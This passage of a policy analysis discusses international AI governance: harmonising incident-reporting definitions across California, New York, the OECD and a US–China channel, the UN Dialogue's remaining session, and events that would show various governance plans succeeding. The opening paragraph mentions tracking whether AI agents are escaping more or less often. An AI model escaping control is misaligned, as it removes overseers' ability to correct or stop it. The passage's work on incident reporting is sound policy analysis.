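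Incident reporting would be a good place to start, because several bodies are working on it separately. California requires reports of four kinds of incident and has coordinated its definitions with New York. The OECD has its own classification, which some specialists want others to adopt. The United States and China have a channel but no public threshold. If each of them counts different events, nobody will be able to tell whether AI agents are escaping more often or less. The Dialogue's co-chairs could compare the definitions and ask governments to agree on a common core, which they could do without any power over the bodies involved.

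The Assembly has provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and Guterres, the Dialogue's most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of 2026. The specialists doubted in July that the Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem. In September the two countries agreed on one, but they did so without the UN.

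### Events that would show a plan working

Each plan could produce a result within a year or two that would be hard to dismiss:

- **Binding limits.** The United States and China accept the same written limit on what a model may be able to do, and each lets outsiders test a model against it. A declaration without the tests would prove much less.
- **The UN forum.** Governments in New York agree on a definition of a serious AI incident, and a body outside the UN, such as the OECD or the US–China dialogue, starts to use it. A decision to continue the Dialogue after 2027 would show only that governments like the meeting.
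- **National leadership.** One government warns the other about an incident involving its own country's model, and the other acts on the warning. The public might not learn of this for years, so a published threshold for warnings would be a more visible sign.
- **WAICO.** A member receives computing power or training that it can go on using if it later buys from an American supplier. Ratifications will show that the organisation exists, and a project like this would show that it does more than find customers for Chinese companies.
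- **Common rules.** The EU's postponed obligations take effect in December 2027 without another delay, and a frontier developer changes a product worldwide to meet them.
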